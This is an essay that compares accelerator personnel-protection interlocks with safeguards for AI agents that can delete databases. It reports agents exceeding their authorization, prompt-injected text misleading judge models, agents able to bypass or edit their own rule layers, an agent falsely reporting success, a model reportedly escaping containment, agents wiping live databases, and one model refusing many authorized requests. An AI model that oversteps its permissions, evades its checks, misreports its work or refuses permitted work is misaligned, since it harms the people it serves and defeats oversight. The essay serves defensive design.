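In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs when they faced only ordinary pressures, such as a vaguely worded request, and in 17.6% when someone had planted a malicious instruction. They overstepped less often when they consulted the user before finishing (14.0%, against 21.6% otherwise). This doesn't prove that asking helps, because the tasks in which agents ask may differ from the rest.

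The tasks recreate situations in which agents had already gone wrong, so the 19.2% is not an estimate for everyday use. The figure also leaves out any unauthorized action that wasn't on a task's list. The runs were limited to five minutes, so they provide little evidence about cases like Yue's, where an instruction seems to have disappeared during a large job.

### A second model as judge

The agent has less influence over a judge, a second model that reviews each call, provided the company keeps the judge's instructions out of the agent's reach. But the judge reads text that the agent wrote or retrieved, and Ray's experiment showed how easily planted text can mislead a judge. If the agent and the judge both read the same support form, one sentence in it could deceive both. They are also likely to share blind spots if they are copies of the same model.

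The company could reduce this risk by giving the judge the exact command and the hosting provider's records, and leaving out the agent's explanation and the customer's text. The judge would then lack some useful context, but the agent would have fewer ways to persuade it.

### Fixed rules in the agent's software

Fixed rules are less vulnerable to persuasion. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing them. Each rule specifies an event that triggers it, the conditions to check, and the response if they hold. In one example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a different action, or have the model reconsider.

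Researchers tested handwritten rules on an agent that controls a robotic arm. Without rules, the agent carried out 79% of the instructions that would break or drop things, and with rules it carried out none. The rate also fell to zero in the other hazard categories, while completion of safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, this mainly shows that rules can stop hazards that people anticipate. In a separate test on code, rules that OpenAI's model o1 wrote from sample cases caught 87% of the risky programs.

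AgentSpec intercepts each step inside LangChain, the framework that also runs the agent. An agent with command-line access and enough permissions might therefore bypass the rules or even edit them.

Progent, another rule language (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), places its check in a module between the agent and its tools. Its policies list the tools an agent may use and the values it may give them, for example allowing messages only to the user's own account. The module blocks any call that matches no rule. Since each task needs different permissions, a language model writes the initial policy and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

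Planted text could trick that model into proposing a wider policy. Progent therefore sends each proposal to a solver, a program that checks by logic whether the new policy would allow any call the old one did not. Changes that only narrow the policy take effect at once, but any expansion needs approval. On AgentDojo, a standard test with malicious instructions hidden in data, Progent cut successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of the policy changes needed approval. An owner can configure Progent to approve every expansion automatically, but that gives up this protection.

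### When a gate helps the agent finish

Ray's judge reduced the share of tasks the agent completed, but *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found that fixed-rule gates can raise it. The study used a simulated airline whose booking tools carry out any well-formed request, including ones the airline's written policy forbids. Without gates, 78% of the agent's failures were silent, meaning that a booking ended up wrong but no tool reported an error.

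They added four gates, small programs that check each proposed change against the booking records. One refuses to cancel a booking unless its fare, timing and insurance make it eligible. Over 250 runs with GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, the gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with 750 runs gave nearly the same gain. A task succeeds only if the records are correct at the end, so blocking a wrong change can help if the agent then finds a permitted way to finish. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they tested it only once.

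The gates helped most clearly in a task where the customer lies to get a cancellation. The agent handled the request correctly in all 16 runs with gates, and in at most 1 of 16 without them. The gate checks the booking record, so the customer's lie doesn't affect the result.

The cancellation gate produced nearly all of the improvement, and all 161 of its blocks were correct. Only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 blocks were correct. Adding gates brought no improvement in a simulated shop whose tools already rejected forbidden changes. Reddy and colleagues didn't test whether stating the same rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked equally well for customers who tell the truth.

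These gates are a poor model for preventing a disaster in one respect, because the call goes ahead if a gate crashes. An accelerator permit, by contrast, disappears when the equipment that supplies it loses power.

### A separate service, or separate hardware

The company can also move the dangerous credential from the agent to a separate service, which checks the agent's requests and carries out the ones it accepts. Even an agent that could edit every file on its own machine would then not have the password for the deletion. Ping Identity's *What is Agent Privilege* describes a commercial product of this type that sits between employees' agents and company systems and inserts the credentials itself.

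Such a service still needs narrow rules. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues point out in *PAuth* that OAuth, a common standard for giving programs access to accounts, grants permission for a type of operation, so someone who wants an agent to send Bob $100 may have to let it make transfers in general. Imbue's *Fine-grained HTTP permissions for AI agents* describes a narrower permission for an agent that saves its research in a note-taking app. The user writes a pattern that matches only requests to create notes, so the agent can't access existing ones.

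For the customer database, the company replaces the agent's administrator account with one that can edit individual records but can't delete tables or access the backups. Changes to table structures go through the new service, because in some databases an account that can alter a table can also delete it. The service runs on another machine, under an account the agent can't use. Before deleting anything, it checks with the hosting provider whether the target is in live use, and it ignores the agent's output on this question.

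The company then has to look for indirect ways the agent could influence the service. If the agent can edit the repository from which the company installs the service, it can change the rules in the next update. If it has access to the provider's records, it could relabel the live database as a test copy. It could also bypass the service with any forgotten token that can delete the database, like the one at PocketOS.

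A networked service could also have a security flaw that a capable agent might find. Separate hardware can remove that route. If the agent ran a pump, for instance, an engineer could install a pressure switch that cuts the motor's power at a set limit and has no connection to the agent's computer. The agent could still change the pressure, but not the limit or the wiring.

A simple switch can't distinguish a legitimate deletion from a mistaken one, so the company can't use hardware for everything. But it can copy the database to a disk every week and have someone unplug the disk afterward. No command can erase an unplugged disk, though the company could still lose up to a week of data.

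### Runtime rules and trained judgement

In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that safety belongs in the software that surrounds a model while it runs, not in the model's training. Training rewards a model for matching an approximation of what people want, and the model can exploit the difference without anyone noticing. When someone gets around a fixed rule, the violation is usually visible, and staff can often correct the rule within hours. Training also covers a limited set of examples, while a list of permitted tools applies equally in situations nobody foresaw. They also want the surrounding software to require evidence of finished work, such as a test result, because agents sometimes report success falsely.

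To support this, they reviewed 52 incidents and identified a runtime measure that could have prevented or reduced the harm in each. This method's weakness is hindsight. A rule that would have stopped the PocketOS deletion is easy to write now, but the company didn't know beforehand that its token could delete anything.

The main objection is that rules miss harms that only trained judgement recognizes. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's rules cover tool calls but not the text an agent produces, and that they work only if people write them correctly and completely. Ng and colleagues discuss an incident in which Air Canada's assistant told a customer about a refund policy that didn't exist, and the airline was liable. A rule about tool calls would not have caught this, because the harm was in the answer itself. Ng and colleagues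 would require the system to check such a claim against a real source, but something still has to recognize that the answer contains a claim worth checking.

Newer models do show better judgement in some respects, but with drawbacks. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of agents on business tasks, found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of unauthorized actions, at 7.7%, but it also refused or put off 31.8% of authorized requests. Google's Gemini 4 Neon did no substantive harm, but in 34.3% of the cases where it lacked authorization, it read protected records before refusing to act, which could already be a breach for a company that holds private customer data.

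The company can use judgement and rules together, much as SLAC uses its access and safety controllers. A careful model makes fewer dangerous requests, just as a locked door reduces how often people walk in on the beam. But the company has less reason than SLAC to let that reduction justify a weaker interlock, because a model's restraint can change with the software around it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's framework and 18.9% in Anthropic's, on the same tasks. The company should therefore choose its gate for deletions assuming that the agent will sometimes request a disastrous one.

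## How an interlock fails to a safe state

The server running the company's new gate might crash, or the gate might lose its connection to the hosting provider and be unable to check whether a volume is live. Whether the customer records survive then depends on how the service handles a deletion request it can't check. Accelerator designers settle this in advance by making interlocks fail-safe, so that the failures they expect, such as lost power or a cut wire, turn the hazard off.

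### From a door switch to a beam stopper

Fermilab, a laboratory near Chicago, already worked this way in 1971. Its linac, or linear accelerator, sped up protons before they entered two larger machines, the booster and the main accelerator. Parry (1971), in *Linac Interlocks, Search-and-Secure Procedures, and Access Control*, describes a hardwired chain that includes the tunnel's five doors, a light beam at each door, a board holding 16 entrance keys, and 11 emergency-off switches. The linac stays off unless all of these conditions hold:

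- all five doors are closed and reset;
- the emergency switches are armed;
- the chain has no ground fault, which is an accidental connection to earth;
- the booster is safe, either because staff have searched and secured it or because the magnet that would steer beam into it is off;
- the main accelerator is safe in the same sense.

SLAC's 17-milliamp loop combines conditions in a similar way. An open door, a cut cable, a loose plug or a dead power supply can each interrupt the current. In any of these cases, the equipment at the end of the loop removes the permit.

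Tao describes such a chain in the areas just upstream of SLAC's X-ray experiment rooms. These areas have no beam stopper of their own, so the chain has to reach one further upstream:

1. Someone opens a door, and the signal from its switch to the area's safety controller disappears.
2. The controller turns off its output, which breaks the current loop.
3. The receiver at the end of the loop detects no current and reports this to the controllers in the beam switch yard, where SLAC directs the beam to its destinations.
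4. Those controllers remove the permit from a stopper in the yard.
5. Without a permit, the stopper moves into the beam automatically.

The stoppers in the experiment rooms, which drop under their own weight, don't even need power to move.

This design causes false trips. A loose plug anywhere on the loop can stop the beam for everyone, even when no one is in danger. Laboratories accept the lost hours of research because failing to trip in a real emergency could kill someone.

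Fail-safe wiring doesn't cover every fault. If two wires touch and bypass a door switch, current keeps flowing with the door open. Safety controllers can check for this by sending test pulses, brief interruptions that should show up at the other end of the wire. Ground faults can cause a similar problem. One connection to earth may do nothing, but a second can let current flow through the ground around an open door switch, so under Fermilab's rule the chain keeps the linac off as soon as the first occurs.

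SLAC uses a signal that is harder to imitate in its newer beam containment system for LCLS-II, an X-ray laser with a superconducting accelerator. *Electronics for LCLS-II Beam Containment System Shut-Off*, by Kadyrov, Chin and colleagues, describes sending permits through optical fibre as a tone of one million cycles per second. A transmitter stuck with its light on doesn't produce the tone, so the fault can't be mistaken for a permit.

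### More than one way to stop the beam

A shutoff device can also fail even when it receives the right signal. A stopper can jam, and the contacts of a large electrical switch can weld together. US rules define a very high radiation area as one where a person a metre from the source could absorb more than 500 rad in an hour. Directly downstream of a one-kilowatt beam loss at CEBAF, the dose rate is about 60,000 times that threshold. Nobody there would have time to notice a jammed stopper and try something else, so laboratories use two or more shutoff devices for such areas.

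These devices give more protection if they work in different ways. Fermilab's linac had a beam stop, which blocked the protons, and a pulse shifter, which changed their timing so that they arrived when the accelerating power was off. A jammed beam stop would have no effect on the pulse shifter.

SLAC also checks whether a stopper has moved. If a stopper in an experiment room has lost its permit but isn't in the beam, relays break the current loop and another stopper goes in upstream. Tao notes that the electronics are already duplicated, so this extra path is worth having only if a substantial share of stopper failures are not electrical.

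The company likewise needs several different ways to stop its agent. Ending the agent's process prevents new tool calls, but a command that has already reached the database server may keep running. The company should also be able to close the agent's database sessions and disable its account. It should then check on the server that the command has stopped, since a successful stop request doesn't prove that it has.

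### Why a trip needs a reset

Fermilab's doors had to be "closed and reset" because a closed door doesn't show that the tunnel is empty. If the permit returned as soon as the door closed, the beam could come back on with someone inside who had shut the door behind them. Interlocks therefore latch, meaning a trip stays in force until someone deliberately resets it, even after its cause has gone. For some trips, staff must search the area again before the reset.

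Latching would also help against an agent that tries again after a block. Suppose a judge misses 5% of violations and an agent makes 20 attempts. If the agent can keep trying after each block, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 64%. If the first block suspends the agent until a person resets it, the chance falls to 5%, because the judge has to miss the first attempt.

This works only with a gate that seldom blocks harmless calls. The judge that Ray tested on an agent blocked 78% of all calls, so a latch on that judge would have suspended the agent almost immediately. A latch is easier to justify on an exact rule, such as the one against deleting a live volume, because the agent should never break that rule in ordinary work.

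This is also why an interlock makes a poor routine off switch. If operators ended every shift by opening a door, the interlock would become the first line of protection, with no backup if it failed. Its switches would wear faster, and a trip would no longer be a clear sign of trouble. Routine use would reveal some broken parts, but laboratories can find those with planned tests. The company can likewise put everyday business rules in the agent's ordinary tools, where the agent can respond to a refusal by trying a permitted method. It can then treat any block by the deletion gate as an incident.

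A latch does not guarantee that anyone investigates before resetting it. In May 2013, a magnet power supply malfunctioned at J-PARC, an accelerator complex in Tokai, Japan. The malfunction sent a pulse of protons into a gold target in about five milliseconds instead of the usual two seconds. An alarm sounded and the beam stopped, but the pulse had already damaged the target, which released radioactive material into the experimental area called the hadron hall. The operators didn't realize this, so they reset the alarm and carried on.

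When radiation levels in the hall rose, staff turned on exhaust fans, which blew some of the radioactive material outdoors. Thirty-four people received measurable doses. The highest was 1.7 millisieverts (170 millirem), less than most people get from natural sources in a year. J-PARC did not report the release to the authorities until the next day.

The alarm had correctly detected the fault, but the operators could clear it without checking the target. The company can make its own reset harder to misuse, for example by having the service refuse a reset after a blocked deletion until it has counted the rows in the live database and a named person has written down why the agent made the request. If blocks happen many times a day, people will start to clear them without looking, as the Therac-25 operator did with her machine's frequent faults.

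### How fast the beam has to stop

A trip also has to come soon enough. LCLS-II's accelerator can produce a beam of up to 1.2 megawatts, or 1.2 million joules per second. If the beam goes astray, the energy it deposits is its power multiplied by the time until it stops:

| Time until the beam stops | Energy at 1.2 megawatts |
|---|---|
| 120 microseconds | 144 joules |
| 200 microseconds | 240 joules |
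| 150 milliseconds | 180,000 joules |
| 200 milliseconds | 240,000 joules |

If all the heat stayed in one place, 240 joules would melt about a third of a gram of copper, and 180,000 joules would melt about a quarter of a kilogram. According to Kadyrov and colleagues, a stray beam of more than 250 kilowatts can damage equipment that protects people unless the beam stops within 200 microseconds. The system's fastest sensors, which detect beam loss, must meet that limit.

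Each of SLAC's zone safety controllers adds about 150 milliseconds, 750 times the 0.2-millisecond limit, so SLAC built a fast path from custom electronics. Industrial safety controllers, which should respond in under 200 milliseconds, handle slower problems such as a loss of cooling water or a wrong magnet current. In *A Streamlined Architecture of LCLS-II Beam Containment System*, Carrone, Cyterski and colleagues planned in 2013 for a 300-millisecond limit on some sensors, but still added a hardwired path beside the controller for urgent cases.

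The furthest sensor is about four kilometres from the electron gun, so a signal sent between them through cable or fibre uses 20 of the 200 microseconds. The fastest shutoff device takes up to 30 microseconds more to act. After safety margins, about 100 microseconds remain for all the electronics between the sensor and the shutoff device. SLAC expects total shutoff times of about 80 to 120 microseconds, depending on the sensor's location.

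That fastest device is a modulator in the laser that frees the electrons. It lets laser pulses through only while it receives a voltage, so losing either the permit or the power supply stops the beam. Two switches in series control the voltage: a fast one and a slower but more reliable relay. The system also closes two laser shutters and cuts the RF to the gun and the first accelerating section.

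The modulator can still fail in a way that the system's automatic checks don't detect. If it became slower, it would keep stopping the beam, but too late. Kadyrov and colleagues conclude that staff must measure its response time periodically.

### Permission that runs out

The simplest fail-safe rule for an agent's gate is to deny by default. A tool call goes ahead only if the gate has confirmed every condition, so a crash, a timeout or a missing record blocks the call.

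*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and Wang, 2026) specifies such a rule for high-risk actions like payments and changes to computer systems. An action goes ahead only if every required piece of evidence is valid. Unknown, missing, expired or conflicting evidence blocks it. A company can set basic rules that later policies may add to but never weaken.

In this scheme, a favourable decision only allows the system to issue an execution grant, which works once and for no action other than the one the gate examined. For the customer database, a grant might permit the agent to delete one named table within five minutes. The service checks the grant again when the agent tries to use it, because the table may have gone into live use in the meantime. The grant ends when the agent uses it, it expires or the company revokes it, and nobody can revive it.

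If two programs present the same grant at the same moment, only one should succeed. Wu and colleagues tested this with 32 simultaneous attempts on a single grant, repeated the test 100 times, and found that exactly one attempt succeeded each time. The test used a small demonstration system that handled one kind of money transfer and kept its grants in memory, so it doesn't show how a large system would behave when its machines or network fail. The scheme also can't ensure that the evidence is true or that the agent has no other way to carry out the action.

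A single-use grant suits a deletion, which may take only moments. A beam can run for hours, so its permit has to be present the whole time. Some agent jobs are more like a beam run. For example, the company's agent might start a job that archives 200,000 closed accounts, and a single check at the start would not help if something went wrong halfway through.

The company can require a heartbeat for such a job. A separate monitor checks that the job is behaving normally and renews the job's permission every few seconds. If a renewal doesn't arrive, the service stops taking new work from the job. Machine designers use a similar device called a watchdog timer, which Tao mentions as a second way to shut a machine off. The agent must not be able to send the heartbeat itself, because a malfunctioning agent could keep renewing its own permission.

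A longer renewal lets the job do more damage after the monitor fails. If the job archives 50 accounts a second and each renewal lasts 10 seconds, it can archive at most 500 more accounts after the failure. A one-second renewal would cut that to 50, but a brief network delay could then halt a healthy job.

### Halting an agent that is already running

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule introduced in August 2026 for when the company's monitoring detects that a model in training or testing has probably crossed a critical security boundary. The system alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

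Like a beam permit, the rule stops the activity when there is doubt. Nobody has to prove that the model is doing harm, and the activity can't continue just because the investigation is unfinished. But the rule depends on people carrying it out, whereas a beam permit is withdrawn automatically. It can also be slow. OpenAI aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, so up to an hour could pass before the pause.

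An automatic halt can fail too. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that in September a person acknowledged an alert at OpenAI, but the automatic shutdown didn't happen, and someone stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later.

In November, OpenAI described a new system that is closer to an accelerator permit. According to *Control Room*, the system connects to all research jobs that run models and stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself goes down.

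*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), explains the mechanism. When a job requests more output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission. If Control Room has failed, or someone has switched it off or tampered with it, the software treats the job as having no permission. The 35-second delay arises because the software reuses a temporary copy of earlier permissions instead of requesting them afresh every time. The copy has the same effect as a heartbeat that lasts up to 35 seconds, and OpenAI is trying to shorten that time.

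The 35-second limit is also one of the safeguards in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. The 日本時事新聞 report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that training jobs now stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

Thirty-five seconds is fast for a system that covers so many jobs, but an agent can do a lot of damage in that time. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports a developer's claim that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The only evidence is a Reddit post that has since disappeared. At a steady rate, the agent would have deleted about 16,400 of those files in the first 35 seconds.

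These are different systems, and Control Room doesn't cover a developer's own computer, so the comparison shows only how the two timescales relate. It also makes the halt look faster than it would be, because the 35 seconds start when someone or something decides to intervene, and a monitor would first have to notice the deletions. The agent could have finished 17 times during a 30-minute review, and the agent at PocketOS needed only one request.

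A halt can therefore limit a long-running problem, such as an agent that slowly corrupts records or keeps probing for access. For a fast and permanent action, the gate has to block the call before it runs, much as an accelerator interlock keeps the beam off while anyone is in the tunnel.

### When stopping does harm

A beam's safe state is nearly always "off". Prompt radiation stops when the beam does, and a half-finished experiment doesn't endanger anyone. An agent's work often has no such state, and interrupting it can itself cause harm.

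Suppose the company's agent is moving payment histories to a new table by copying each customer's history and then deleting the original. If the gate halts the agent halfway, some histories will be in the new table and the rest in the old one. The billing system reads only one of the tables, so it may treat thousands of customers as having never paid.

Stopping can also leave a service switched off. For example, the agent might block new orders in the web shop for two minutes while it changes a table. If it halts before it unblocks them, orders stay blocked. The stakes are higher if the agent operates equipment. An agent that runs a cooling pump can't simply stop the pump when it loses its permit, because whatever the pump cools may overheat.

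The company therefore has to choose a safe state for each kind of job before the job starts. For the web shop, this might be the old table with orders switched on. For a pump, it might be a fixed speed set by a simple controller. The separate service, or the controller, has to bring the system to that state because the agent itself may have failed.

An interlock can't undo some effects. The company can't recall an email after another company's server has accepted it, and it may not get a payment back. It can hold outgoing emails in a queue for ten minutes, so that they aren't sent if the interlock trips during that time. Urgent messages, such as password resets, could skip the queue if they follow a fixed template that the agent can't edit.

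### Making a safe state with rollback and staged deletion

Databases already offer a safe state for many interrupted jobs. A transaction is a group of changes that take effect all together or not at all. If the agent moves the payment histories within one transaction and halts halfway, the database discards the unfinished changes and returns to the old table, a process called rollback.

A transaction covers only what happens inside the database. If the agent asks a bank to refund a customer and halts before recording the refund, rollback doesn't bring the money back. Worse, when the agent restarts, it may find no record of the refund and send it again. The company can reduce this risk by giving each refund a unique number before the request goes out, provided the bank rejects a second request with the same number.

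Rollback is also harder after a mistaken change has taken effect. The company can save a snapshot, a copy of the database at one moment, before each risky job, but restoring it erases every legitimate change made since, along with the mistake. If the company takes 40 orders an hour and someone notices the mistake after six hours, a full rollback would erase 240 orders. Staff would have to recover those orders separately, or avoid the full rollback and repair only the damaged records.

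For deletions, the company can split the action into stages:

1. The agent marks a table for deletion. The service makes it unavailable to other programs but leaves the data in place.
2. The table stays in that condition for seven days. If something stops working because it needs the table, anyone on the staff can restore it within minutes.
3. After the seven days, a named person approves the final deletion, and the service carries it out with a credential that the agent doesn't have.

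The company should still limit which tables the agent can mark, because hiding the live customer table would close the shop until someone restored the table.

The third stage needs a person's approval so that the process fails to a safe state. If the request is forgotten, the data is kept and only takes up some storage space. A timer that deletes the data unless someone objects has the wrong default, because a missed email or a staff holiday would lead to permanent loss. Railway's 48-hour delay has this weakness, although it protects customers far more than immediate deletion does.

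Keeping data can also cause harm. A customer may have a legal right to have personal records erased, and a leaked password file should not stay available for another week. The company needs a faster procedure for these cases, one that requires its own approval and can delete only a narrow set of data.

Staged deletion also doesn't help if the agent overwrites every row with wrong values, because the table never enters the waiting period. The storage system also has to keep earlier versions of the data, in an account where the agent can't delete them or shorten their retention period.

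## Checking that an area is clear before the hazard is enabled

Staged deletion gives the company a week to notice a mistake, but an accelerator laboratory has no such delay if the beam comes on with someone in the tunnel. Closed doors don't show that the tunnel is empty, so laboratories send people in to search it, and the interlock withholds the beam permit until they have finished.

### Search and secure, step by step

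SLAC's 1996 description of an earlier PPS covers a typical enclosure, a shielded room with an outer door and an inner gate at one end and a gate to the next enclosure at the other. The search goes as follows:

1. The control-room operator announces that a search is about to start and that people should prepare to leave.
2. The operator logs each searcher's entry and releases a key to each of them from the key bank, a rack by the door.
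3. A searcher turns a key at the door while the operator releases the latch. The searchers go in, close the outer door behind them and leave the inner gate open.
4. One of them walks to the far end, checks that the gate there is closed and presses a button called Search Preset.
5. They work back towards the entrance, making sure nobody is on the far side of the beamline.
6. They close the inner gate, leave, close the outer door and return every key.
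7. The operator resets the interlocks. A searcher outside the door and the operator in the control room then press their Search Reset buttons at the same time.
8. The operator starts the warning. A siren alternates with a recorded voice, and the lights flash for two minutes.
9. When the warning ends, the logic grants the permits.

The logic enforces much of this order. The Search Preset button works only if a key is missing from the bank and the inner gate is open, as they would be with a searcher inside. The button is at the far end of the room, so someone has to walk the whole length to press it. Once the inner gate closes, the searchers have about two minutes to get out, return the keys and complete the reset before the preset expires and they have to start again. Pressing the two reset buttons together ensures that the operator knows the search has taken place.

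If a door opens or someone presses an emergency-off button, the logic cancels the search, and the team has to repeat all of it. Checking only near the door wouldn't be enough, since anyone who came in could have walked anywhere. The US Department of Energy's non-binding *Accelerator Facility Safety Implementation Guide* (2014) also recommends a new search after a loss of power, signal or communication. The system can't detect an open door while it is down. The guide makes an exception for enclosures whose entrances still have an undisturbed lock or tamper-proof seal.

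The warning is for anyone the searchers missed. The recorded voice tells them to press the nearest emergency-off button and leave. Afterwards the lights stay dim as a further warning to anyone still inside.

The interlock logic can confirm that a searcher walked to the far end, but not that they looked behind the equipment on the way back. Whether they look there depends on the written route. The Department of Energy's guide recommends a separate procedure for each enclosure. It also suggests that people who know the enclosure, but come from outside the area being searched, review the procedure and walk the route. Someone who has worked there knows where a colleague might be out of sight, such as under a magnet support or up a ladder behind a cable tray.

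A search is also a convenient time to test the equipment. SLAC's *NLCTA Experimental Hall PPS Interlock Checklist* (2006) requires tests during the search after any period of unrestricted access, or after more than seven days of controlled access. The searcher checks that the keys can't be removed without a release, operates each door switch, and presses all three emergency-off buttons while the operator watches the signals. The engineer in charge may skip the tests if they are certain that the work inside didn't affect the interlocks.

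### Access modes, keys and head counts

A full search every time someone needs to tighten a bolt would waste a lot of beam time. SLAC's enclosures therefore have up to four access states:

| State | What may be on | Who may enter |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted Access | No beam, no exposed electrical hazards | Anyone, without a key |
| Controlled Access | No beam, no exposed electrical hazards | People the operator has logged in, each carrying a key |
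| Restricted Access | Electrical hazards, but no beam | Only test teams following a special procedure |
| No Access | Beam and electrical hazards | Nobody |

After Permitted Access, operators have to search the enclosure before the beam returns, but after Controlled Access they can skip the search because the keys show whether anyone is still inside. Each person takes a key on the way in and carries it throughout, an arrangement safety engineers call a trapped key. The interlock keeps the beam off while any key is missing, so people working by the beamline don't have to trust the operator to remember them.

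This works only if everyone who enters has a key. Two people could go in on one key, or someone could give their key to a colleague to return. At SLAC, the operator checks on a camera that each person has a key. The Department of Energy's guide also recommends recording every name and time, which operators compare with the people who came out. It recommends limits on how many people may enter and how long controlled access may last before a new search. The record is more likely to be wrong when more people enter and access lasts longer.

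### Hanoi, 1992

The research accelerator at the Hanoi Institute of Nuclear Physics fired electrons at a tungsten target to make X-rays. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *An Electron Accelerator Accident in Hanoi, Viet Nam* (1996) found that the room had no interlock on its door and no warning signal inside. Staff relied on word of mouth to check that the room was empty.

On 17 November 1992 the facility's director and two assistants were irradiating samples of gold ore. A compressed-air tube could have moved the samples in and out, but they decided to change them by hand because the first irradiation took only an hour. They positioned the second sample and left the room. Halfway to the control room, the director asked one assistant to fetch soap and turned round as if heading for a sink in the courtyard. On her way, the assistant told the operator that the machine could be switched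 on.

The director had gone back to adjust the sample. He handled it about three times, with his hands 3 to 30 centimetres from the target, and at some point the beam came on. He later vaguely recalled hearing the noise the machine makes when it starts, but he hadn't reacted.

When the assistant couldn't find the director in the courtyard, she ran to the accelerator room and found its door open. She shouted his name, probably too faintly for him to hear over the cooling equipment, and then ran to tell the operator to stop the machine. The beam had been on for two to four minutes. The director's hands were exposed for only a few seconds, but within months he had lost one hand and two fingers of the other.

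Several parts of SLAC's procedure could each have prevented this. A door switch would have kept the beam off while the door was open. A key in the director's pocket would have kept it off even with the door closed, and a siren with a two-minute delay would have given him time to leave. The institute had a radiation detector in the entrance passage and illuminated signs outside the room, and both were reportedly working. But they only showed that the beam was on and could not stop it.

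The assistant had seen the director leave the room, so she had no reason to doubt her message, but he went back in after she last saw him.

### Production taken for a disposable copy

An agent can make a similar mistake about which system it is working on. On 28 July 2026 a coding agent erased the live database of a developer's personal website. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) quotes a post in which the developer wrote that this happened within ten minutes of trying the tool.

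The agent, Claude Opus 5, was repairing the database's structure with Prisma, a tool for managing changes to a database's structure. To plan a change, Prisma can use a shadow database, a disposable database that it wipes and rebuilds from the record of past changes. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` and gave the live database's address as the shadow database's address, so Prisma wiped the live database.

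The wipe affected all 22 tables. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that the site lost nearly 130 entries about software tools, along with its users and their reviews. Two tables disappeared altogether because the record of past changes was out of date and didn't include them. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

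"Diff" usually means a comparison, so a gate that searched the command for destructive words would have found none. The command was dangerous only because one address was in the wrong field. To catch that, a gate would have had to check what was at the address.

SLAC's logic has a similar rule for letting people into an area: two separate switches on each stopper must confirm that it is in.

The company's service can likewise connect to the address in a request and check what is there. It can compare the database's unique identifier with the hosting provider's list of live systems, and look up when the last order arrived. If an order came in three minutes ago, the database is probably live, whatever its name suggests. The service needs both checks because the list may be out of date and a live shop may have had no orders overnight, and it should refuse the request if the results disagree.

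### A backup that disappeared with the database

In February 2026 another agent deleted a live system together with its backups. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer whose DataTalks.Club offers online data courses, gives a first-hand account under the name alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. Grigorev was using Anthropic's Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description. Terraform records what it manages in a state file, and Grigorev had left that file on an old computer. The deletion then happened in four steps:

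1. Without the file, Terraform assumed that nothing existed and started building duplicates of the live system. Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.
2. While the agent was doing this, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it.
3. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live system. Grigorev didn't notice.
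4. The agent announced that it would run `terraform destroy`, since Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. This seemed logical to Grigorev, who let it continue.

The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with the network and servers around it. Grigorev looked for the nightly backup and saw in the log that Amazon's cloud service had made one at 2 a.m., but it had been deleted with the database. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. This required a faster support plan, which added about 10% to the cloud bill.

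PocketOS had a similar problem. Crane reports that Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so the agent removed both with a single request. In each case, the owner couldn't reach the data and had to rely on the provider to recover it.

Backups also fail without any agent involved. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the Swedish broadcaster TV4 investigated the loss of a finished series and found that human error had caused the deletion and that a backup had failed. A Swedish newspaper had reported in October 2026 that an AI agent deleted the series. Editors had to cut it again from the raw footage, which delayed it until 2027.

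Grigorev now tests every night that the latest backup can be restored to a working database, because a list of backups doesn't show this. At about 3 a.m., a program builds a new database from the backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and runs a simple query that counts the rows in one table. It then stops the database but keeps it until the next day as a spare. Grigorev also keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, so another `terraform destroy` can't remove them.

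Counting the rows in one table shows that the database opens, but another table could still be empty. The customer database company can compare row counts for all its main tables with the live system and look up a few recent orders in the restored copy.

### A search procedure for the company

Suppose the company's developers made a copy of the customer database in the spring to try out a new table structure. The agent now proposes to delete the copy to save storage costs. The separate service handles the request like a search:

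1. It identifies the target by connecting to it, checking its identifier against the provider's list and finding out when the last order arrived.
2. It restores the latest backup of the live customer database on another server and compares the contents, in case the first step was wrong.
3. It lists every program and person that has connected to the target since the spring.
4. It shows the exact effect, including each table it would delete, the number of rows and anything that depends on them.
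5. It tells everyone on the list from step 3 and starts the seven-day wait of staged deletion, with access to the target blocked.
6. It repeats the quick checks, asks a named person for approval and then issues a single-use grant.

If a check fails or something changes along the way, the service starts again from step 1. For example, if someone restores access on day five to finish a report, the earlier results no longer count, just as a search no longer counts if a door is opened afterward.

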